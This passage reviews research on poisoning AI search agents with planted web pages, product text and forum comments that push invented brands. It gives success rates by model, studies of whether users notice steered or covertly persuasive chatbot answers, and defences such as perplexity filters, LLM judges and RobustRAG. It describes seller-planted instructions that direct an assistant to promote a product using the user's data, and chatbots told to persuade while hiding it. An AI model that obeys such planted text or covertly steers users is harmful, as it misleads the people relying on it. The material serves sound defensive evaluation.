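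Bi and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. They built a private collection of 72,039 real web pages and added 770 planted ones, five for each of 154 invented brands of products such as sunscreen, power banks and children's shoes. The agents saw only titles, addresses and dates in the search results and had to choose which pages to open. The researchers counted a run only if the agent had seen a planted page that named the brand.

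The planted pages came in three versions, all making the same false claim. The first stated it plainly, the second put it in a guide, review or ranking, and the third added ratings, certificates and reports that seemed to confirm it. The table gives the share of exposed runs in which the answer recommended the invented brand, including weak recommendations such as "worth considering".

| Model | Plain claim | Guide or ranking | Apparent confirmation |
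|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% |

Newer models are therefore vulnerable too. More elaborate evidence helped the attacker with Claude Opus 4.8 but made no consistent difference with Kimi K3. Each percentage comes from at most 120 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

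Both tests included DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so its results can be used to compare them. The three SearchGEO attacks that used visible false evidence succeeded on this model 39% of the time on average, the same as the average over the three columns here. If the tests are about equally hard, difficulty doesn't explain why the rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30–52% for Claude Opus 4.8. They are different models, but the questions may also matter. SearchGEO's questions were about health, money, law and security software, while the questions here include choosing a laundry detergent, where a bad choice does little harm. Claude was less suspicious of OpenClaw when the task was harmless, and it may also be less suspicious of detergent. Nobody has tested this by giving both models both sets of questions.

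### Whether more searching protects the answer

An agent that searches repeatedly has more chances to find evidence against a false claim. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared three designs on 300 cases, using 17 models from 2025. In the simplest, a program searches once with the user's exact words and passes the results to the model. In the second, the model can search up to three times. The third is a deep-research design that splits up the question and searches in up to three rounds. The researchers added one unreliable website, only to the results of the first search.

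With GPT-4.1-mini, the bad site produced the intended harmful answer in 90.5% of cases in the simplest design, 77.8% in the second and 57.4% in the third. The researchers kept only cases in which a bad site had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, which inflates these rates and makes the comparison between designs more useful than the rates themselves.

The simple explanation is that making more searches protected the answer. When Dong and colleagues forced the second and third designs to make nine searches each, the attack succeeded in 36.7% of cases with the second design and 46.2% with the third, deep research. When the second design could decide when to stop, the attack's success rate stayed near 74% even with nine searches allowed, because the agent usually stopped early. A label such as "deep research" does not guarantee how many searches an agent will make.

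Later searches in this test were always clean, so each one diluted the bad site further. With WARP, the same Reddit thread may come up repeatedly. Luo and colleagues describe a study called Breadcrumbing, in which a single planted page often had little effect on an agent that kept searching, but adding one entry to the results of every search made the attack succeed significantly more often. They argue that researchers should measure an attacker's strength by the number of planted results per search, not by the total.

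Bi and colleagues made a similar comparison in which later searches could return more planted pages. They ran Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B both as agents and with a single search followed by an immediate answer. Both models recommended invented brands less often as agents, even on questions where the planted text had reached them in both setups. But they were not reliably better at recognising why the evidence was bad.

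Part of the reason may be that the agents rarely checked the brand itself. With the standard prompt, they made between 5 and 12 searches and page visits per question on average. But agents looked specifically for independent evidence about the invented brand, and opened a new, genuine page that provided some, in only about 2% of exposed runs. SearchGEO also shows that the number of searches alone doesn't reliably predict which models resist attacks better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times per question and accepted 9.1% of attacks, a higher rate than two models that searched far less.

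More reasoning before the answer did help. With reasoning mode on, Kimi K3 recommended an invented brand in 38.1% of exposed runs, compared with 47.8% with it off. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rate was 34.2% with reasoning on and 50.3% with it off. Turning reasoning off to get faster answers may therefore make the agent easier to steer.

### Recording a full run

An operator can test its own agent as Zhang and colleagues did, using a program that alters search results before the agent receives them. The operator should log every query, the pages each search returned, the pages the agent opened and the final answer.

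The clean runs need search switched on. Dong and colleagues asked a model 1,000 health questions with and without search, and its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases even though nobody had planted anything.

The program should add the planted text to only the first search in some runs and to every related search in others. Comparing these runs shows how much the agent's apparent resistance depends on later results not containing planted text. Other runs can compare one planted source with two or three from different kinds of site. The evaluator also has to estimate how often three of an attacker's pages would appear in real search results for the same question, which SearchGEO did not measure.

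The questions should cover both products the model probably knows well and products too new for its training data, since GPT-5.4-mini resisted nearly every attack on the first kind and almost none on the second. Some should concern real but little-known products. If the agent calls those fake, its low attack success rate comes partly from rejecting everything unfamiliar, including legitimate new products.

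## Finding out whether users notice

When a search agent recommends an invented product, the attack can still fail if the reader doubts the recommendation. But the answer gives the reader little reason to doubt it, and in experiments few people notice even heavy-handed steering.

### Why a steered answer looks normal

Users read the model's answer and usually none of the text behind it. In the WARP experiments, the planted text was a single short comment among many retrieved pages. Someone who reads only the model's report sees the recommendation but not the original Reddit thread, where they might have wondered why one commenter was so keen on a company that nobody else mentioned.

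Opening the page may not help users notice the text, because it can be invisible there. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes an early example from March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. The commands that Khodayari and colleagues found in server headers are even harder to see, because browsers don't display headers.

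People recognise an advertisement partly by its tone and its place on the page. The model also removes both cues when it paraphrases a source in a neutral tone. Chen and colleagues point out that planted text can work through placement and repetition, as advertising does, but without the signs that people would use to recognise that they are a target.

A citation looks the same whether it leads to a planted page or a reliable one, and it makes the answer more believable either way. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 Americans read answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding reference links raised trust in the answers, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) also found that citations increased trust, even when they were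 random. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations, though people who already have doubts may be more likely to check.

Users never see the answer the chatbot would have given without the planted text. Asking again doesn't reveal it, because answers vary from run to run even without an attack. This matters most when an attack removes a competing product, because nothing in the answer shows that the product is missing.

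### How often people open the sources

The best recent data come from browsing records. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed 68,879 distinct Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, Google's summary at the top of the results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages, and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

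The true figure for cited sources may be somewhat higher than 1%. The researchers reran the searches in April to see which sources Google cited, and some sources had probably changed by then. They also recorded at most three sources per summary and looked only at the next page a person visited.

People describe themselves as much more diligent about checking sources. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often click on the links. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* that one in four British ChatGPT users say they click through.

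The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of everyone surveyed in 27 countries always or often click through, but only 9% used chatbots for news. Among those who did, the journalism network GIJN puts the share at 42%. The browsing records and the surveys measure different things, since someone who "often" checks news stories may never check a recipe. Still, a gap this large suggests that an evaluator should record clicks instead of asking about them.

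People rarely check an answer's sources, even when their task is to judge the answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%. No other chatbot had higher rates, yet satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, and the chatbots date from mid-2025.

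### An experiment with 2,012 book buyers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the largest test of whether people notice a chatbot steering them. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to each choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Without telling them, the researchers designated a random fifth of the books shown as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

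One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
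| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing sponsored books first made little difference, so the chat format alone doesn't explain the effect. Persuasion nearly tripled the rate compared with the search page. The results were similar for all five models.

The warning and labels roughly doubled detection, but sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. Concealment reduced the chatbot's influence, but the chatbot still got far more people to choose sponsored books than placement did.

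**Scoring detection.** After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured. Their score was the share of those products that really were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%.

The average therefore combines two things:

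detection accuracy = share who reported bias × average accuracy of those who did

With open persuasion, 22.3% of participants reported bias and were right about which books were sponsored 80.1% of the time, giving an overall detection rate of 17.9%. The rate is low because most participants noticed nothing, not because they guessed wrong. With concealment, 14.6% reported bias and were right 68.0% of the time.

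The score doesn't penalise people for missing sponsored books, so someone who names one correctly and overlooks three others scores 100%. Every condition included some promotion, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people would suspect a neutral chatbot. The published figures imply that about 10% of people reported bias when the chatbot only placed sponsored books first (3.6% ÷ 37.6%). The books they named were sponsored only 37.6% of the time, so many of these people were probably guessing.

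Users' satisfaction with a recommendation is poor evidence that nobody steered it. Participants could keep the book they chose or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions, so people who had been persuaded to choose a book valued it about as much as anyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions and by 1.2 points on the search page.

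The chatbots often promoted a book by making the others sound dull. With open persuasion, their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and they added more caveats to the other books. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats, but this is only a correlation because the researchers didn't vary the tactics. A user who looks for excessive praise could easily overlook this tactic.

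In this experiment, the operator gave the model an instruction that applied to the whole conversation, and the model could identify which books to favour. An outsider who plants text on a web page controls one source among several and normally can't tell the model how to answer follow-up questions. The 61.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of what planted text can achieve.

Users might notice planted text more or less often than the participants noticed sponsorship. A model that treats a false claim as fact may state it without a sales pitch, so its answer may resemble the neutral descriptions, where almost nobody identified the sponsored books. But the participants had agreed not to look up the books elsewhere, while a real shopper could discover that an invented brand has no other reviews. The experiment also involved a cheap product and a single session, and people may be more careful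 with a medicine or an investment.

### No direct test with human users

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people notice when text planted by an outsider has changed a chatbot's answer. The closest is *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which measured whether a manipulated recommendation leads the user to accept a product, but used language models to play the users.

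In the tests, a seller controls only the text about its own product and knows nothing about the user, but the assistant can read the user's notes, preferences and history. The seller plants instructions in the product text for the assistant to keep the product in focus, connect it to whatever the assistant knows about the user, and offer help with the next step, such as a setup checklist. The assistant then writes a personal argument for the product, which the seller couldn't have written without knowing the user.

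GPT-5 was the assistant, and six language models, including GPT-5, took turns playing the user. Compared with neutral text, the planted text raised the share of simulated users who chose the product by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The product always met the user's basic requirements, so recommending it was not absurd.

This suggests that people might also miss the influence because the argument can consist of true statements about the product and the user's own preferences. But a language model playing a shopper can't show what a person would notice. For that, we have to rely on indirect evidence from operator-controlled chatbots and measurements of the answers themselves.

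### Influence that the success rate misses

In SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues counted recommendations of the attacker's product and also measured whether failed attacks had changed the answer. A language model compared each answer with a reference answer and the attacker's goal, and scored it from 0 (no shift towards the goal) to 1 (a complete shift). The researchers subtracted from this the score of the same agent's answer to the same question with clean search results. They called an increase of at least 0.3 without a recommendation a *silent shift*. For instance, an answer might repeat the attacker's claims about a product without recommending it.

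Silent shifts occurred in 15.0% of failed attacks that used three sources linked by citations, compared with 9.6% for one source with faked authority and 8.8% for three sources that seemed to agree independently. Of the 572 attacks with linked sources, 213 (37%) succeeded outright and another 54 shifted the answer silently, so the planted text had a marked effect in 47% of cases.

Some of these shifts may be ordinary variation between runs. Attacks that hid text in the page's code, or put a false claim only in the search extract, produced silent shifts in 2.5–2.7% of failures, even though answers in failed attacks moved slightly away from the attacker's goal on average. Repeating the clean runs and scoring the difference between them would show how often a shift of 0.3 happens by chance.

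Answers looked less credible when an attack had succeeded. In a second scoring pass, a language model was given only the question and the answer, without being told whether an attack had taken place. It rated the answer's credibility from 0 to 1, based on factors such as factual basis, tone and warning signs. Chen and colleagues call this the *stealth score*. It averaged 0.79 for failed attacks and 0.39 for successful ones. Linked citations, the most successful attack, also produced the least credible answers.

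So a careful reader might spot many successful attacks, which is more encouraging than the book experiment. But the auditor was GPT-5.4-mini, which, unlike a shopper, had the task of looking for problems. It may also be able to tell which brands exist. Nobody has checked whether its scores predict what people find suspicious. The two averages also aren't a matched comparison, because some models and questions contributed many more successes than others.

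A user might ask the chatbot to check its own answer. In the Reuters Institute survey, 33% of those who got news from chatbots had already asked one to assess a source's reliability. Chen and colleagues had each model rate its own answers to their consumer-technology questions, using the same criteria.

| Outcome of the attack | Outside auditor | Model that wrote the answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
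| Failed (669 answers) | 0.747 | 0.796 | 0.049 |
| Succeeded (189 answers) | 0.297 | 0.609 | 0.312 |

The models rated their manipulated answers 0.31 higher than the auditor did, though still lower than their other answers. A user who asks the model "Is this reliable?" would therefore probably get too much reassurance. Asking a different model in a new conversation would be better.

### Warnings during the conversation

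Two experiments from 2026 tested whether software can help people by pointing out manipulation while they talk to a chatbot. As in the book experiment, the researchers instructed the chatbot to manipulate users rather than planting web pages.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) put an animated dog beside the chat window. A separate language model checked each of the chatbot's messages for flattery, bias towards a brand, claims to human feelings, unrequested topics and harmful advice. When it found one, the dog barked and asked the user to reconsider. In an experiment, 150 people each planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used these tactics in 10 of its 28 messages. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative.

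| Help that participants received | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance significantly, by 18 percentage points. In one of the steered choices, the chatbot favoured the more expensive and lower-rated of two hotels. Half the participants without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warning. Requiring a written reply did not help further, though with 30 people per group the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference.

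None of the versions significantly increased flagging, and 80% of participants flagged nothing. People can therefore resist steering without reporting it. They can also see a disclosure and still not resist, as most participants in the book experiment who saw "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book. An evaluator should measure what people choose as well as what they say they noticed.

Some harmless messages also triggered warnings. In the group with dismissable warnings, the classifier flagged about 4 of the 18 messages that weren't meant to be manipulative and missed about 1 of the 10 that were. Roughly a third of the warnings were therefore false alarms. The compliance rate counts only the manipulative suggestions, so it doesn't measure whether the warnings also put people off good ones.

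Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave users more detailed explanations. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal, such as nudging someone towards risky investments. After the third reply, about half of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, small tags marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a reply highlighted the relevant words and explained the tactic and the motive it might serve.

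Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. Participants who saw the warnings also rated the advice as more biased and trusted the chatbot's intentions less. Yet 40.5% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

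This is a large effect, but the warnings relied on information that a real product wouldn't have. The chatbot planned each reply by choosing a tactic, and the interface based its warnings on that plan. A real product would have to detect tactics automatically from the text. When the researchers tried this, their classifier agreed with human judges barely more often than chance, and the two human judges agreed with each other only moderately.

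The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so the 78% may include distrust that participants would have felt towards good advice too. Li and Aral found a similar effect when they coloured parts of AI search answers to show how certain the model was. The colouring reduced trust whether the certainty was low or high.

Both interfaces may also miss the effects of planted text, because they look for signs of manipulation, such as flattery or pressure, in the chatbot's own words. An answer that repeats a false claim from a web page in a neutral tone may contain neither, and the software would need information about the sources to detect the problem.

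### Designing a user test

An evaluator can start to fill this gap in the research by testing directly whether users notice the effects of planted text. The safest approach is to collect answers in advance from a private copy of the system, with and without planted text about an invented product. The evaluator should keep several answers of each kind, including some with silent shifts, because a single clumsy answer could decide the result. Each participant then sees one randomly chosen answer with working links to copies of the sources.

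Tests of whether users notice manipulation need a control group that uses an unmanipulated chatbot, because some people suspect a chatbot even when nobody has manipulated it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 13.2% of the people who talked about money with one manipulative chatbot, and 28.9% of those who talked with another, mentioned a possible hidden motive without being asked. Nobody who talked about money with a neutral chatbot did. After conversations about emotional problems, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7% for the manipulative chatbots and 2.5% for the neutral one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

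Each participant should see only one version of the answer, because real users don't have a second one to compare it with. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), participants also see only one version, get a cover story that is true but broader than the real question, and say at the end what they think the study was about. An evaluator could describe the test as research on how people shop with chatbots. Participants should be free to open links and search elsewhere, and the software should record when they do.

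**Ask open questions first.** A question about bias tells people that there may be some, so the order should be:

1. Have the participant choose a product and explain the choice.
2. Ask whether anything about the answer seemed unusual.
3. Ask whether anything seemed to favour a particular product.
4. Ask which product and which source, and how sure the participant is.
5. Explain the planted text and offer the choice again.

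Step 2 measures what people notice unaided, and steps 3 and 4 measure what they can find once someone has raised the possibility. *SusBench* (2025) used a similar order after adding manipulative pop-ups and offers to shopping websites. Of its 29 participants, 25 believed the pop-ups and offers came from the websites themselves. People can see something clearly without realising it doesn't belong there, so researchers should ask participants where they think a claim came from.

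**Count false alarms.** Let H be the share of people who report steering after a manipulated answer, and F the share who report it after a clean one. If people who notice nothing still raise false alarms at the rate F, the share who really noticed is

noticed = (H − F) ÷ (1 − F)

The book experiment can illustrate this, although its control is imperfect: a neutral chatbot that placed sponsored books first. That control puts F at about 10%. When the chatbot persuaded openly, H was 22.3%, so roughly 14% of participants really noticed the persuasion. When it concealed the persuasion, H was 14.6%, and the estimate falls to about 5%.

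Detecting small differences like these takes many participants. The formula for the number of runs needed to compare two versions of a page also applies here. It gives about 140 people per version to distinguish 22% from 10%, and about 800 per version to distinguish 14.6% from 10%. A pilot with 20 colleagues can reveal confusing questions, but it can't establish that users would notice an attack.

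A test of a warning needs four groups, because the warning can also affect people who receive an honest answer.

| | Clean answer | Answer changed by planted text |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | How often people reject a good recommendation anyway | How often people accept a bad one |
| Warning | How many more good recommendations people reject | How many fewer bad ones they accept |

The evaluator should let the real detection software decide when to show the warning, so that its mistakes affect participants too. If a warning cuts acceptance of both the planted product and an equally unfamiliar legitimate product from 60% to 40%, it has made people more cautious about unfamiliar products without helping them tell which ones to trust.

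## Choosing filters and other defences

A warning appears only after planted text has shaped the answer. The operator of an AI search system can act earlier by filtering pages, blocking some sites, comparing the retrieved pages, or making the model more resistant to planted text. None of these defences works against every kind of planted text, and most also affect some legitimate pages.

### Perplexity filters

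A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × sum of log Pr(token | all earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Strings of unrelated tokens can have a perplexity in the thousands.

Nimase and colleagues divided the perplexity of each edited product description by that of the original. A ratio above 1 means the edit made the text less predictable.

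| Edit | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|
| GCG string | 8.97 |
| StealthRank string | 4.32 |
| RAF string | 1.56 |
| Authoritative rewriting | 0.86 |
| Tree search | 0.77 |
| Added quotations | 0.70 |
| All rewriting styles combined | 0.43 |

The first two stand out clearly, and RAF strings less so. A filter can't catch the rest, because they make a description more predictable. Zhang and colleagues found the same with the comments they planted for search agents. On average, 300 altered search extracts had lower perplexity than 300 clean ones of the same length. A strict filter would remove real Reddit users' comments before the attacker's.

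A filter that measures the perplexity of a whole page can also miss a short adversarial string. Suppose 480 tokens of ordinary prose have a perplexity of 20 (an average negative log probability of 3) and a 20-token string has a perplexity of 8,100 (an average of 9). The perplexity of the whole page is exp((480 × 3 + 20 × 9) ÷ 500), or about 26, which looks normal.

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring a page in windows of ten tokens and using the worst window. Its threshold, set without any optimised strings to test on, caught only 22% of 1,776 StealthRank texts. The right threshold for those texts was less than half as high, and would still have caught only 23–63% of them, depending on the model that produced them. An operator therefore has to set the threshold on its own catalogue, using real optimised strings as test cases. Once the threshold is set, the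 filter takes little compute, since a very small language model can run it.

### Word lists and language-model judges

Nimase and colleagues also tested two filters that check the content of descriptions. One is a list of 24 words and 54 phrases, such as "best" and "top choice". The other is a language model that judges whether a description contains material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer.

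The word list wrongly flagged 6% of the unedited descriptions, so the researchers set the judge's threshold to give the same false-positive rate. They then replaced every flagged edit with the original text and recalculated the normalised rank gain. The last column shows the results when either filter could reject an edit, at a combined false-positive rate of 10%.

| Edit | Gain with no filter | Gain left by the judge | Gain left by the word list | Gain left by both |
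|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank string | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| RAF string | 0.026 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Authoritative rewriting | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| All rewriting styles combined | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Tree search, Llama as attacker | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Tree search, Qwen as attacker | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |

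The judge eliminated the gain from the optimised strings, but the best rewriting method kept 0.108 of its 0.125 gain. The judge flagged 31% of that method's rewrites, but mostly ones that had failed to promote their product. It missed more than 90% of the rewrites that had moved a product to first place. A catch rate can therefore make a filter look useful when it stops hardly any successful attacks. The gain left after filtering is a better measure.

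The judge, a Qwen model, flagged 60% of the tree-search texts written by a Llama model but only 22% of those written by the same Qwen model. Perhaps it is less likely to flag text in its own style, but Nimase and colleagues used only one judge, so this is a guess. A cautious operator would choose a judge from a different model family than the one attackers are likely to use, as far as the operator can tell.

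Thresholds also transfer poorly between collections of text. When the researchers set the judge to flag 5% of honest descriptions in four collections, it flagged 43% in the fifth. The word list flagged 20% of the honest texts in a collection that included news articles and debates, where words like "first" and "must" have ordinary uses.

None of the attackers in this benchmark tried to fool the judge. Tamber and Lin showed that injected text can deceive language models that grade relevance, so the detection rates are probably optimistic.

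### Why a small error rate can flag mostly honest pages

Suppose an index holds 10,000 pages, of which 100 are manipulated. A filter catches 60% of the manipulated pages and wrongly flags 6% of the honest ones. It flags 60 manipulated pages and 594 honest ones, so only about 9% of the pages it flags are manipulated. It misses the other 40 manipulated pages.

In general, if a share b of all pages is manipulated, the filter catches a share r of those, and its false-positive rate is f, then

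share of flagged pages that are manipulated = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

This reaches one half when b = f ÷ (r + f). With the figures above, at least 9% of all pages must be manipulated for that to happen. Nobody knows the true share for shopping pages, and it surely differs between product searches such as "best VPN" and general ones such as "history of the teapot".

An operator who deletes whatever such a filter flags will therefore mostly delete legitimate pages. The operator would do better to use a fast filter to choose pages for a slower check, or to lower a flagged page's rank a little. A much lower false-positive rate helps a great deal. At a rate of 1.2%, a filter that catches 90% of manipulated pages would correctly flag 90 pages in the same index and wrongly flag 119.

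### Looking for persuasion

Yu and colleagues report roughly those last two figures for SCI-Defense. Its judge scores each listing from 0 to 1 on each of five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims about popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. In practice, the system flags a listing when any one device reaches about 0.8. It moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, so sellers can see it and appeal.

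The researchers tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 texts made with CORE, the method that promotes a product with reasoning or fake reviews. The defence caught 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted a product into the top three.

These are strong results against one kind of attack. On web pages, where an argument sounds less like a sales pitch, detection fell to 50% for reasoning and 77% for reviews. Other kinds of manipulation got through more often:

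| Planted text | Caught by SCI-Defense |
|---|---|
| Forged authority or fake popularity, appended to a listing | 100% |
| Invented expert quotations | 69.8% |
| Invented citations | 12.7% |
| Added statistics | 2.7% |
| A confident tone | 2.1% |
| A long list of every possible user and use | 0.8% |

The attackers did not know how the filter worked. Yu and colleagues partly tested an attacker who does, by cutting the CORE texts to the length of an honest description. The shortened texts reached the top three in 17.5–19% of cases, compared with 51% at full length, but the filter reduced their success only to 15–19%. The researchers left a full test against attackers who know the scoring rules to future work. They used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the attacks, rank the products and judge the texts. A stronger judge from the same company agreed with it on nearly every flag, but they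 tried no other model family.

The paper comes from the same University of Illinois laboratory as CORE. It lists TopCited.ai, the GEO platform built from the laboratory's work, among its affiliations and says that the site already uses SCI-Defense, so the researchers have an interest in both the attack and the defence. The figures may still be right, but they would be more convincing if they were reproduced with attacks developed by someone else.

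Two blunter options are to have a language model paraphrase every listing in neutral words and to cut every description to 500 characters. On a subset with 105 successful attacks, paraphrasing blocked 98, while cutting descriptions and SCI-Defense each blocked 104. But paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of products with honest listings out of the top three and cutting descriptions pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

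Paraphrasing worked better than SCI-Defense, however, against attacks that don't argue. Of 51 successful rewrites with invented quotations, statistics and the like, paraphrasing blocked 35 and SCI-Defense only 10. But paraphrasing also undid 30 of 44 harmless style edits that had put a product in the top three, while SCI-Defense undid none. An operator who paraphrases everything will therefore often remove the advantage a product gains from good writing.

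In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) train the ranker itself to discount optimised pages. Their system, GEO Defender, learns from sets of three pages that answer the same question: an original, a version of it rewritten by a GEO method, and another relevant page. The ranker learns to put the rewritten page below the other two, and a penalty keeps it from reordering those two.

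To handle rewritten pages that still reach the answering model, a second language model compares cases where the defence worked with cases where it failed, and turns the differences into written guidance. The answering model receives this guidance with each question. Across seven generative engine optimisation (GEO) methods and five answering models, the average attack success rate fell from 50.3% to 6.2%, while the system kept 94.1% of its use of honest evidence. The defence needed only 36 training cases.

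It is hard to define what counts as an attack, because the rewritten pages keep their facts. The honest pages in the training sets are the ones that nobody rewrote, so this ranker may be unable to distinguish an attacker from a shop that moves its true prices and warranty terms to the top of the page. The 94.1% may therefore mean little for publishers who have optimised their pages honestly, though it is reassuring for those who have never optimised them.

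### Refusing or screening some sites

An operator can judge text by its source instead of its content. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM, one of the research agents they had attacked through comments on Reddit and similar sites. They removed eight sites with user-written content from its search results, so that comments there could no longer reach the agent, and reran all 176 questions.

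The reports got slightly worse. Co-STORM did not search more to replace the missing pages, so it retrieved 10.2 pages per question, down from 12.5, and gave 12.9 citations, down from 14.9. The average quality score, which a language model assigned on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26, and a measure of how varied the sources were fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

By these measures, the drawback is small. However, the researchers warn that the quality score mostly reflects how well the model writes, and that the measure of variety doesn't fully capture the informal, first-person style that sets forum posts apart. Forum posts by other customers may be the most useful evidence for someone trying to cancel an internet contract.

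Blocking also does nothing about sites missing from the list or established sites that have been hacked. Most of the publishing sites that Liu and colleagues examined let strangers easily open an account and post, and a fixed list would have to keep up with all of them.

A less drastic version has a language model screen each user-written page for signs of manipulation. This would add one to five calls per question, increasing the number of calls the three agents make by 7–11%. Screening every retrieved page would increase it by 33–61%. The screening model would have the same problem as the judges above, since real users also praise products and name brands.

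### Comparing the retrieved pages with one another

A planted page written to match the question may look fine by itself but have little in common with the genuine sources. *GRADA* (2025) describes a ranker that favours documents resembling the other retrieved documents. Against PoisonedRAG, the ranker cut the attack success rate from 55.7% to 26.1% in one test and from 46.5% to 29.0% in another. The reduction was only about 10% on HotpotQA. Its questions require facts from several documents, so the genuine documents don't necessarily resemble one another.

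Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, offer something rarer, a guarantee. Their method, RobustRAG, works like this:

1. Split the retrieved pages into groups, which can be as small as one page.
2. Have the model answer the question separately from each group.
3. Extract the keywords from each answer and count each keyword once per answer.
4. Keep only the frequent keywords, and have the model write the final answer from those without seeing the pages.

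If each group is a single page, one planted page can spoil only one answer and add at most 1 to any keyword's count, whatever it says. For some questions, this limit is enough to prove that the final answer stays correct, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. RobustRAG could prove this for 38% of a set of questions about current events. With no attack, it answered 71% of them correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It cut the success rate of attacks using PoisonedRAG and injected commands from over 90% to about 10%.

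The language models were from 2023 and earlier, but the counting argument doesn't depend on the model's age. However, Xiang and colleagues mostly assumed one planted page in ten, and they point out that no method can succeed from the pages alone unless the useful honest pages outnumber the planted ones. There may be no useful honest pages about a brand-new product.

Recommendations are harder still because honest pages rarely agree on the best coffee machine, whereas they tend to agree on the height of a mountain. Suppose ten pages each recommend one machine. Seven are honest, and no machine gets more than two of their votes. The other three belong to one attacker and all name the same machine, which wins with three votes. An attacker can therefore win without a majority if its pages outnumber the honest pages that agree on any one machine.

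### Scoring sources by informative agreement

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, tried to fix simple voting. Their method splits the sources into two halves. It drafts a summary from one half, breaks the draft into separate claims, and uses these to test the sources in the other half, so that no source can influence the claims on which it is judged. A language model records whether each source supports a claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. For any two sources,

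score = rate of agreement on the same claim − rate of agreement on mismatched claims

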